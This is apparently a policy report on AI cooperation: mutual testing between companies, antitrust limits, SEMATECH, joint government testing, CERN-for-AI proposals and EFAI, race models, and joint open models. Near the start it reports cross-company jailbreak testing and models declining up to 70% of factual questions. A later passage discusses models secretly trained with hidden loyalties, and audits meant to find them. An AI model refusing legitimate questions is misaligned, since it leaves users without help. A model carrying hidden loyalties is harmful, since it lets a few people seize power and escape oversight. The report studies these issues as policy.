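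OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On tests of factual accuracy they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

Anthropic publicly rated a competitor's model as highly as its own, which is encouraging. The exact comparisons are less reliable, because Anthropic used a Claude model as the judge and, in one test, OpenAI replayed attacks that people had originally devised against OpenAI's models. Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. All the models were already available to the public, so the exercise could not have prevented a dangerous release.

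A rival's tests are more useful when they differ from the developer's own. Suppose a developer finds 70% of the serious flaws in its model. A rival that finds half of the remaining flaws raises the total to 85%, while one that uses similar tests and finds only a tenth of them raises it to 73%. OpenAI reported that many of Anthropic's tests matched its existing priorities, but that some covered less conventional subjects, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders.

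Commercial rivalry can easily disrupt this kind of access. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. A contract would make access more secure. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the two companies were negotiating a binding one in September 2026 but had not concluded it. Each would test only models the other already sold, and would promise not to keep the data. Testing models before release would be more useful, but it would show a competitor what the company planned to release.

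### When cooperation between competitors is illegal

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September 2026 it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three companies also plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, which would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

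Lawyers have warned that such coordination could break American competition law if it restricts output, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to consider an exemption for safety work. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thinks the companies don't need one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories could use safety rules to protect their lead.

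The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

A safety motive does not excuse competitors from American antitrust law. An American engineers' society banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not allow companies to defend themselves by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

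Companies can also use joint research to do less than they would have done separately. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers, alleging that they had used an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. A group of AI developers could similarly agree on a weak safety standard so that none of them had to spend more than the others.

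Amodei and Lehane may disagree partly because they have different agreements in mind. An agreement to delay new models reduces the companies' output, so it carries much more legal risk than an agreement to test one another's released models, which does not reduce output. The risk of a shared standard falls between the two, and grows if large companies use the standard to shut out smaller ones. Legislators could avoid the legal risk of a delay by requiring every developer to wait, since obeying a law is not a private agreement between competitors.

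### What the chip industry's consortium achieved

Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research for companies with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The Act requires courts to judge a research joint venture by the rule of reason, which means weighing its effects on competition. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who wins an antitrust suit against them can normally recover only the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. Congress later extended the Act to joint production and to organisations that set standards.

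The Act covers joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. It does not protect members who exchange price or sales information that the research does not require, and it generally does not protect a promise to limit research outside the venture. The Act therefore suits mutual testing and pooled research fairly well, but not an agreement to slow down.

The best-known research venture funded jointly by competitors and a government is SEMATECH, which 14 American chip companies formed in 1987 because they were losing market share to Japanese companies. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The US Department of Defense added about $100 million a year until 1996.

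The chipmakers in SEMATECH first planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to reveal their best ones to competitors. The consortium then concentrated on helping equipment suppliers build better machines, which all the members could buy. AI developers could similarly help the suppliers of testing software.

American chipmakers regained their lead over Japan in the early 1990s, but it is hard to say how much SEMATECH contributed. Japan's economy had slumped, Korean firms were taking business from Japanese ones, and American companies had moved into more profitable kinds of chip. Three of SEMATECH's founding members left in those years.

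In 1996, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. This may mean that members stopped duplicating one another's work and got more from each dollar. It also suggests that the subsidy did not increase the total amount of research. In a case study the same year, Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan found that members benefited from the sampled projects, but they relied heavily on the members' own estimates.

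A shared safety fund could lead developers to cut their own safety budgets. Duplicated work is mostly waste when two companies solve the same manufacturing problem, but it is useful in safety testing because a second team may find what the first one missed. Companies that join the fund should therefore promise to maintain their own safety spending, which would also reduce free-riding.

### Joint exercises by government institutes

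Governments began testing models together in November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that evaluate AI, ran a trial before its first meeting in San Francisco. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the trial, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a text.

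Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which studied whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The institutes tried more than 6,000 translated prompts on two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safety behaviour varied between languages. No single institute probably had enough native speakers to check all the answers.

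The third exercise, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The institutes looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States helped lead the first exercise, but the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* does not list it as a participant in the third. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

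The institutes were more interested in agreeing on how to test agents than in ranking them. This was sensible because different test methods can give different results for the same agent. If an agent succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time, an institute that gives it one attempt has a 20% chance of seeing it succeed, while an institute that gives it five has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success. The two governments could then draw opposite conclusions about the agent. Common methods should prevent that, but they do not require any company to fix the problems the institutes find.

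### What rival states could study together

The network's members are mostly friendly with one another, and China is not a member. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers what states that distrust each other could safely study together. It notes that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

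Joint safety research between rivals carries four dangers, in their view. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival to catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw in shared tools. Bucknall and colleagues then apply these to four areas of research:

| Area | Example of joint work | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or one side could build in a way to fake compliance |
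| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States could push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or research software | A rival could use them to build stronger or harmful systems |
| Evaluation | Testing what models can do | Testers could reveal ways to improve a model, or secrets about weapons and cyber defence |

Some researchers judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to work on together. A method for proving how much computing a developer used confirms the developer's claim without revealing how to build a better model. The partners could guard against hidden flaws by publishing the method's design and paying outsiders to look for faults.

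Rivals find it harder to collaborate on evaluation because testers often need to get the best performance out of a model to see how dangerous it could be, and the methods they use can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Rivals could still work together on less sensitive tests, such as those for false or biased content.

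Bucknall and colleagues based these conclusions on reasoning from examples and did not measure how much information joint projects leak. They left the benefits of each area for later work. Governments have done much of their joint technical work on evaluation, one of the two harder areas, but mainly with allies and on subjects that reveal few secrets. Verification is probably the best place for rival governments to start, because neither side could trust an agreement to limit dangerous training runs without a way to check it.

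## Laboratories shared by several states

Verification lets rival governments cooperate while each keeps its own AI programme. Governments that trust one another can go further and jointly fund one laboratory. Advocates often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics centre near Geneva. GCSP, a Swiss security-policy institute, credits the AI researcher Gary Marcus with first proposing the idea publicly, at a summit in Geneva in 2017.

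### What kind of body CERN is

In 1953, twelve European states signed the treaty that established CERN, and Slovenia became its 25th member in 2025. The members govern it through a council on which each state has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, but all existing members must agree to admit a new one.

Each member state's contribution to CERN depends on its national income, so Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the total. A state can leave, but while it remains a member it cannot wait to see what the others pay before paying its own share. This removes most of the free-riding that hampers voluntary pledges and lets CERN plan machines that take decades to design and build.

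Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes CERN's main function as providing equipment that is too expensive for others to build. CERN's own staff build and run the accelerators at a single site on the French-Swiss border, and physicists from universities come to use them. CERN's convention forbids work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

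Founding CERN took nearly five years. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, recounts that the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory at a conference in Lausanne in 1949. The convention establishing CERN came into force in September 1954. About as much time passed between the start of BLOOM's training run and December 2026, so states that took as long to negotiate an AI treaty might build a laboratory for obsolete technology.

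CERN's founders also had advantages that an AI laboratory would lack. No company was trying to sell the same discoveries. The founders were mostly Western Europeans from one discipline, and the Nobel laureates among them could enlist sympathetic diplomats, according to CERN Courier's *New CERNs for a fractured world*.

### What the proposals keep

Politicians have used the comparison with CERN loosely. In the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the EU's plan for AI gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI". Gigafactories would give many companies and scientists access to chips but would not have a common research programme. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that CERN could grow from a modest facility because a binding treaty committed its members to it, and that the Commission's plans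 fall far short of such a commitment.

The most detailed European plan is *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Member countries would keep ultimate control, as they do at CERN. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the work still served its mission and the other on expanding and deploying it. CFG would start with EU and other European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It proposes an EU Joint Undertaking, the legal form that EuroHPC already has, so the laboratory would not need a new treaty.

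CFG's proposal differs most from CERN on openness. It includes tiers of membership, so that the laboratory could admit more countries without giving all of them sensitive technology. CERN can publish everything because its results, such as measurements of the Higgs boson, are of little use for causing harm, but a laboratory that built a dangerous model could not safely do the same.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* also gives up the single site, asking for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units in at most five places. Spreading the chips makes it easier to find enough electricity and to satisfy several host countries, and developers can now train one model across distant sites. However, spies would have more buildings to break into. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, wants experts in a common location, which is closer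 to CERN's model, but he is mainly concerned with research on AI's risks, which needs far fewer chips.

Equal votes may be the hardest feature to copy. A country that supplied most of the chips or the leading company would be reluctant to let smaller contributors outvote it. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill suggested a different precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, gave members votes according to their investment, and the United States began with 61%. This system made it easier for the United States to join but gave the other members little protection from it.

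*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), by the American research institute RAND, found that people had used the comparison with CERN for bodies with different forms, functions and purposes. It sorted these into five concepts and proposed comparing their value with the five-forces model, which the business scholar Michael Porter devised to assess an industry. The forces are rivalry between existing firms, the threat of new firms, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. RAND proposed this method because it thinks governments should work out which concept would be most valuable, and what coordination it would require, before they commit to one.

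Porter's five forces give reasons to doubt that a state laboratory should build another chatbot. It would compete for staff with companies that can pay more, and users could choose a free open-weight model instead. A few chipmakers would have considerable power over its costs. Research too far from a product to interest companies looks more promising, because the laboratory would have fewer rivals. But the model is designed to identify strong market positions. Safety research benefits people who never pay for it, so a laboratory could score poorly on all five forces and still be worth funding.

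### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven states launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) on 2 December 2026 and have chosen the less commercial kind of work. EFAI will consist of a consortium and a laboratory. To pool their computing time, the states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form under EU law for joint digital projects. The consortium will own shares in the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time between them.

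Libnanews reports that an advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research directions and the rules for sharing public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck institutes and the physicist Marylou Gabrié. They serve as individuals, which should make it easier for them to disagree with their governments or employers. Nobody has yet said how the consortium will vote, or whether the committee will keep any power once the laboratory has a director.

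Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in cash, computing time and engineering help. The founders have not disclosed how much is cash, and accounts differ on who is contributing. Super Express attributes the whole sum to AMD and Schwarz Digits, whereas Libnanews lists them only among the founding partners. If AMD contributes mostly its own chips, the laboratory may have to design its software around them, and AMD would gain a prominent customer for hardware that competes with Nvidia's.

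The public contribution is even less certain, because the states are still studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. They have not said how many hours each country would provide, or on which machines. The Élysée values the first phase at more than €1 billion, including the €800 million. At €2 an hour, the 500 million GPU-hours alone would be worth €1 billion. The Élysée's total therefore seems either to leave out many of the hours or to value them well below the commercial price.

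Even with every expected contribution, EFAI will be small compared with the plans that inspired it. *EU needs a CERN moment*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), estimates that a world-class developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or at least €10 billion a year. The private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year, less than 2% of that annual cost. The chips CFG asked for would provide about 3.5 billion GPU-hours a year, counting two GPUs in each GB200 unit, which is 35 times the amount the states are considering.

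The founders say they want open science, but they also hope that researchers will start companies. They have not decided how to license results, models or weights. Publishing everything at once would leave a start-up with little exclusive technology to sell, while granting exclusive licences would mean that taxpayers in seven countries had paid for one firm's advantage. CERN's convention settled this question in advance, and the EFAI states could do the same in the consortium's statutes.

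### A race that Europe wants to win

Detailed accounts of the launch in Libnanews and Super Express mention no safety aim. The Élysée's headline presents EFAI as a way to advance European research in "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Europe controls. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes what was apparently an earlier version of the plan, which included research on AI agents among its priorities. Agents raise safety questions, so the new director should say whether they remain on the agenda.

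President Macron told the summit where the states launched EFAI that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The day before the launch, EU ministers in Brussels had called for a global agreement on AI safety, and Germany's digital minister had told the meeting that Europe must catch up with the leading developers, according to UA.News' *Ministrowie UE wezwali do globalnego porozumienia w sprawie bezpieczeństwa AI*, which summarises a Politico report. Governments can sincerely want both, but a new laboratory does more to help Europe catch up than to make AI safe unless its founders give it safety duties.

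EU law may not impose those duties. The AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The Act might therefore not cover much of the work at EFAI's laboratory, at least until the laboratory released a model for other uses.

### The safety argument for pooling

The first safety argument for a shared laboratory is that it would pool expertise. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, AI policy researcher Brundage compares current AI development to a world in which one person designs each building alone because laws or mistrust keep architects from collaborating. A team could combine its knowledge and put up a safer building. Brundage says he is not sure a CERN for AI is the right overall plan, but thinks it deserves serious consideration.

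The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* adds that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced AI safe and reliable, and that the EU should not depend on foreign companies to find out. This is a good argument for publicly funded AI safety research, but it does not by itself show that the public should pay for a more capable model, since many safety researchers can work on models that others have released.

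The second argument is that partners have less reason than rivals to cut corners. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

### A model of the race

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest

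score = c − s

wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. In equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that raises its safety by a tiny amount δ gains δ/n, because the extra safety matters only if it wins. It also lowers its chance of winning by δ/μ, and each lost victory costs it e × s. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

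s = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams reduce s because each team has less chance of being the one whose precautions matter.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', its best choice becomes

s = c / (1 + e(n − 1))

again up to a maximum of 1. A weak team now knows it can win only by taking risks, and stronger teams respond by taking more risks themselves. If all the capabilities are public and e is 1, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it chooses s = 0.3. If it chose a higher s, the second team could drop its precautions and win.

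These rules give the following average risks of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| Number of teams | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages depend on the chosen values of e and μ. Merging five teams into three cuts the risk from 60% to 33% in the first column, but halving the enmity between five teams cuts it further, to 20%. Extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when enmity is very low. If e is 0.1, μ is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the average risk from 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions.

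In this model, the harm comes from knowing how capable rivals are, not from knowing what precautions they take. If the teams could check one another's precautions and punish cheating, they could all promise to be safe and keep that promise without losing ground. The model therefore doesn't undermine the case for verification, though inspectors would need to confirm a team's precautions without revealing how close that team was to finishing.

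The result also depends on the assumptions that one team wins everything, that the losers' AI systems can do no harm, and that the teams choose their precautions once, with no regulator to set a minimum and no chance to learn from accidents. In practice, several companies sell models of similar quality, and a dangerous model from the company in fourth place could still cause a disaster.

The most questionable assumption is that every precaution slows development. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a proposal for a group of "bridge powers" to build AI together, argues that valuable industries will not use AI widely until they can control and trust it. If so, a developer could gain customers by making its models reliable, which would weaken the incentive to neglect faults that customers notice. It would do less about rare dangers, such as a model helping someone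 make a biological weapon, because most of the people at risk are not customers.

### The case for several projects

A single laboratory could end the race between its members and still be dangerous, because its leaders would have no rival. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also doubted that it would slow the race overall. A merged project might have a longer lead over China and could use some of that time for safety, or it might alarm China into going faster.

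In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see such a project as a threat and might sabotage it. One large, visible site is also easier to attack than several scattered ones.

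A centralised American project could reduce the risk of misuse by insiders by adopting safeguards that Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar proposed in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They wanted the instructions that govern models' behaviour to include rules against using AI to seize power. Independent auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, such as secret training to obey one official. Several bodies would also have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group could use them alone.

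These safeguards are sensible, but they would be hard to keep in a secret national project. Its leaders could cite security to refuse an auditor access, and the auditor would have no competing laboratory's model for comparison. In a project owned by several states, each government would have its own reason to insist on seeing the audit. Shared ownership therefore gives some of the protection that several separate projects would, as long as no single state holds all the weights and chips.

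Whether more projects make AI safer also depends on the task. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of discovering an important safety method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, and all five benefit if it publishes the method. A single laboratory might have better staff, but its managers could commit everyone to the wrong approach. AI Central made a similar objection to the EU's choice of one consortium for its Grand Challenge.

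Having several laboratories, however, makes dangerous weights harder to protect, because a theft from any one of them is enough. If each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. A single laboratory would be a more tempting target, but even if its risk were double, the chance would be only 20%.

Governments should therefore want many groups studying and testing AI, and few training the most dangerous systems. A single shared laboratory that did both would make training more secure but research less varied. Governments would do better to share the secure computers, let several independent teams use them, and have a separate body decide which training runs were too dangerous.

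### Replacing competitors or adding one

Merging laboratories reduces the number of competitors, but founding a new one would add a sixth team in the first column of the table and raise the risk from 60% to 67%. Some proposals for an international laboratory avoid this by closing competing laboratories. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes that one international body develop advanced AI while governments stop everyone else from doing so.

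That plan would depend mainly on the legal ban. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments should first seek an agreement with inspections, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which states reached a political agreement and then tightened the technical rules with experts' help. The essay would support a joint laboratory as part of a pause that brought Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project, but expresses doubt that such an offer is likely.

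A company could also promise in advance to join. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that valued safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a project qualified, and its investors have much more to lose now than in 2018 if it stops competing.

EFAI adds a laboratory, and its founding states have announced no plan for any existing developer to close or slow down. At the same summit, Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML promised to build computing capacity for advanced models. EUROPA is still developing its own model.

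At its present size, EFAI is nevertheless unlikely to make the race much worse. Suppose the two leading developers have capabilities of 2.0 and 1.4, and everyone knows it. The lead is 0.6, so the risk is 40% when e is 1. A new laboratory with a capability of 0.5 would not change the risk, because the leader would still worry only about the developer in second place. A new laboratory with a capability of 1.8 would cut the lead to 0.2 and double the risk to 80%. If the two leaders merged instead, and the next developer had a capability of 0.8, the lead would be at least 1.2 and the risk would fall to zero.

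On this reasoning, EFAI would be most dangerous if it achieved Macron's aim of catching up. But it could also intensify the race while still far behind, by publishing a better training method that the leader already knew but the second developer did not, which would narrow the gap between them. EFAI could publish its safety findings with much less risk, which is one more reason to settle the licences for each kind of result separately.

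The states still have time to make EFAI useful for safety, because they have not yet set up either legal body. They could use the consortium's statutes to reserve a tenth of the computing time, or up to 10 million GPU-hours a year, for safety research. They could also release computing time for large experiments in stages, after tests by people outside the laboratory. The consortium will control the public computers, so it could enforce both rules, but only if the laboratory cannot avoid them by using the private partners' machines.

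## What joint AI projects have delivered

The seven states' laboratory has not started work yet, but other joint projects have released models that anyone can compare with those built by single companies. The newest come from Switzerland and from OpenEuroLLM, which published its first official model in early December 2026.

### Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. ETH Zurich runs CSCS, so in practice only two institutions had to agree. They launched the programme behind the model in December 2023, with more than 10 million GPU-hours and about 20 million Swiss francs. The first release was on 2 September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*). Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained both models on 15 trillion tokens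 from more than 1,000 languages, and 40% of the data was not in English (PCtipp, *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar*).

DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the July 2026 update, which also accepts images and sound and can handle documents four times as long. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that it is still weak on some key tasks and that the developers plan version 2.0 for 2027.

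OpenEuroLLM has 20 members and a budget of €37.4 million. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD's Finnish subsidiary Silo AI is co-leader. The project began in February 2025, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'Europa pubblica Prelude 9B*. Its first model, Prelude 9B, has 9.1 billion weights. OpenEuroLLM's release note, *Prelude 9B*, reports that the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer. Training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule, which counts six operations per weight per token. That would be about 1.5 million GPU-hours at the efficiency of BLOOM's training, or two months on those chips.

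OpenEuroLLM's model was late. In March 2026, the consortium's *First year progress and next steps* set out a plan to release an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer. The coordinator, Jan Hajič, said in iDNES.cz's *Češi staví evropskou AI. Brusel ji pak ale možná zakáže vlastní regulací* that the only European centre able to train the largest models, in Germany, had been out of action for half a year. He estimated the resulting delay at several months and expected the project to need an extension beyond January 2028. The German breakdown may not account for all of the delay, because the consortium trained Prelude in Italy.

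### Six projects side by side

The table compares five finished models with models from single companies, and also lists the non-profit that ARIA cancelled. The 6ND rule puts the models' training compute on one scale, even though they were trained on different chips.

| Project | Partners | Operations in training | Start to release | Result | Single-company model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion weights | Hugging Face, two French public bodies, volunteers | 3.9 × 10²³ | 18 months, to July 2022 | 29.9% on MMLU | Meta's OPT-175B: 31.8% |
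| StarCoder, 15.5 billion | Hugging Face, ServiceNow, volunteers | 0.9 × 10²³ | 8 months, to May 2023 | 33.6% on HumanEval | OpenAI's code-cushman-001: 33.5% |
| Marin, 8 billion | Stanford researchers, outside contributors | 6.1 × 10²³ | Unclear; released when the project went public in May 2025 | Ahead on 14 of 19 benchmarks | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B |
| Apertus, 70 billion | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | 63 × 10²³ | 21 months, to September 2025 | 67.5% average on six tests | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B: 67.3% |
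| OpenEuroLLM's Prelude, 9 billion | 20 universities, companies and computing centres | 5.5 × 10²³ | 22 months, to December 2026 | About level across languages, behind in German | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B |
| ARIA's non-profit | None chosen | None | Cancelled after about 14 months | None | None |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%, so neither BLOOM nor OPT had learned much of what it tests. In HumanEval, a model writes short Python programs, and its score is the share that work at the first attempt. The six Apertus tests cover reasoning and common sense. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) read the Prelude results off the consortium's charts, which also show Prelude scoring higher in German than Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Apertus model.

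Stanford researchers ran the comparison of BLOOM and OPT. In each of the other four, the joint project ran the tests, so it could choose the benchmarks and the competing model. OpenEuroLLM also warned that it had not specifically checked whether its German test questions appeared in the training data.

Several of the rival models were also old, and joint projects have mostly matched what a company could do a year or more earlier. OpenAI's code-cushman-001 was from an earlier generation, and two months before StarCoder's release OpenAI had reported a HumanEval score of 67% for GPT-4. Llama 3.1 was ten months old when Marin's model appeared and 14 months old when Apertus did. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which came out a few weeks before Marin's model, scored roughly nine points higher on MMLU.

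BigCode did better with its next model, StarCoder2, released in February 2024. ServiceNow trained the smallest version, Hugging Face the middle one and Nvidia the largest. The largest, with 15 billion weights, scored 46.3% on HumanEval, against 37.8% for Meta's Code Llama 13B, released six months earlier. But it took about twice as much computing to train as Meta's model.

### Comparisons at similar computing power

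Only three of the comparisons are between models trained with roughly the same amount of computing. Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same number of weights and were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Marin's model took about 15% less computing to train than Llama 3.1 8B. Luccioni and colleagues put the electricity used in training at 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM and 324 for OPT, so BLOOM probably used somewhat more computing. OpenAI never published the computing figures for code-cushman-001. Alibaba trained Qwen3, the generation before Qwen3.5, on 36 trillion tokens, 3.6 times as many as were used for Prelude.

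If working together made the models worse, the effect should be visible in these three comparisons, but Apertus came out level, Marin slightly ahead and BLOOM slightly behind. A simpler explanation for BLOOM's deficit is that only about 30% of its training data, or about 110 billion tokens, was English, while Meta trained OPT almost entirely on English. MMLU is in English, so it doesn't measure BLOOM's performance in its other 45 languages.

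Language coverage probably hurt Apertus's performance too. With 40% of its data in other languages, it had about 9 trillion tokens left for English, including most of its mathematics and code, compared with almost 14 trillion for Llama 3.1. OpenEuroLLM instead devoted 80% of Prelude's data to English, mathematics and code, leaving about 2 trillion tokens for the other 34 languages, an average of 59 billion each. This helps on standard benchmarks but fits poorly with Hajič's aim of similar quality in every European language, and the consortium admits that Prelude is strongest in the languages with the most data.

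Restrictions on training data seem to harm models less than developers often fear. In 2025 Dongyang Fan and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus, trained small models with and without websites that had asked AI developers not to crawl them. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but it harmed performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few publishers hold much of the best text. OpenEuroLLM and its partners also built MixtureVitae, a dataset of permissively licensed and other low-risk text. OpenEuroLLM reports that models trained on it matched or beat those trained on strong datasets without such limits, especially in mathematics and code. Both findings come from models much smaller than Apertus 70B.

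Legal uncertainty may be a bigger problem. Hajič fears that the EU will tighten its copyright rules after the consortium has spent €35 million on a model, and that nobody will then be allowed to use it.

### Where the time went

The effects of coordination are easier to see in the projects' schedules than in their models' scores. BigCode's two lead companies had their own computing clusters and released StarCoder in eight months. OpenEuroLLM had funding from February 2025 but did not announce its main computing grant, of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, until December (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). One EU programme had paid for the staff, while EuroHPC decided separately on computing time. Granting the funding and computing time together could have saved several months.

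A single company can move faster still. Mistral released its first model in September 2023, less than four months after announcing its first funding round. But that model was small and aimed mainly at English. OpenEuroLLM spent some of its 22 months on work that Mistral did not have to do, such as preparing data in dozens of languages and documenting everything for publication.

The best way to test the effect of coordination would be to compare a company and a consortium that used the same public machines. A model from OVHcloud, a French cloud company, makes this nearly possible. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* reports that the company trained the 7-billion-parameter model entirely on European supercomputers, including Jean Zay, where BigScience trained BLOOM. The search engine Qwant already uses the model and reports answers 20% faster than before. If someone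 tested it against Prelude and both developers published their GPU-hours, we would learn more than we can from the table about how coordination affects the computing time needed.

Consortia can also compete with one another for public computing time. EuroLLM, a separate European project, has its own grant of 2 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*. EuroLLM and Prelude each cover 35 languages, including every language planned for EUROPA, which is still under way. EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM have shared some work, however, making a large set of synthetic training text for languages with too little existing text.

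### The position in December 2026

Joint projects are furthest behind in building the most capable models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* gives the same average gap on a different index. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on.

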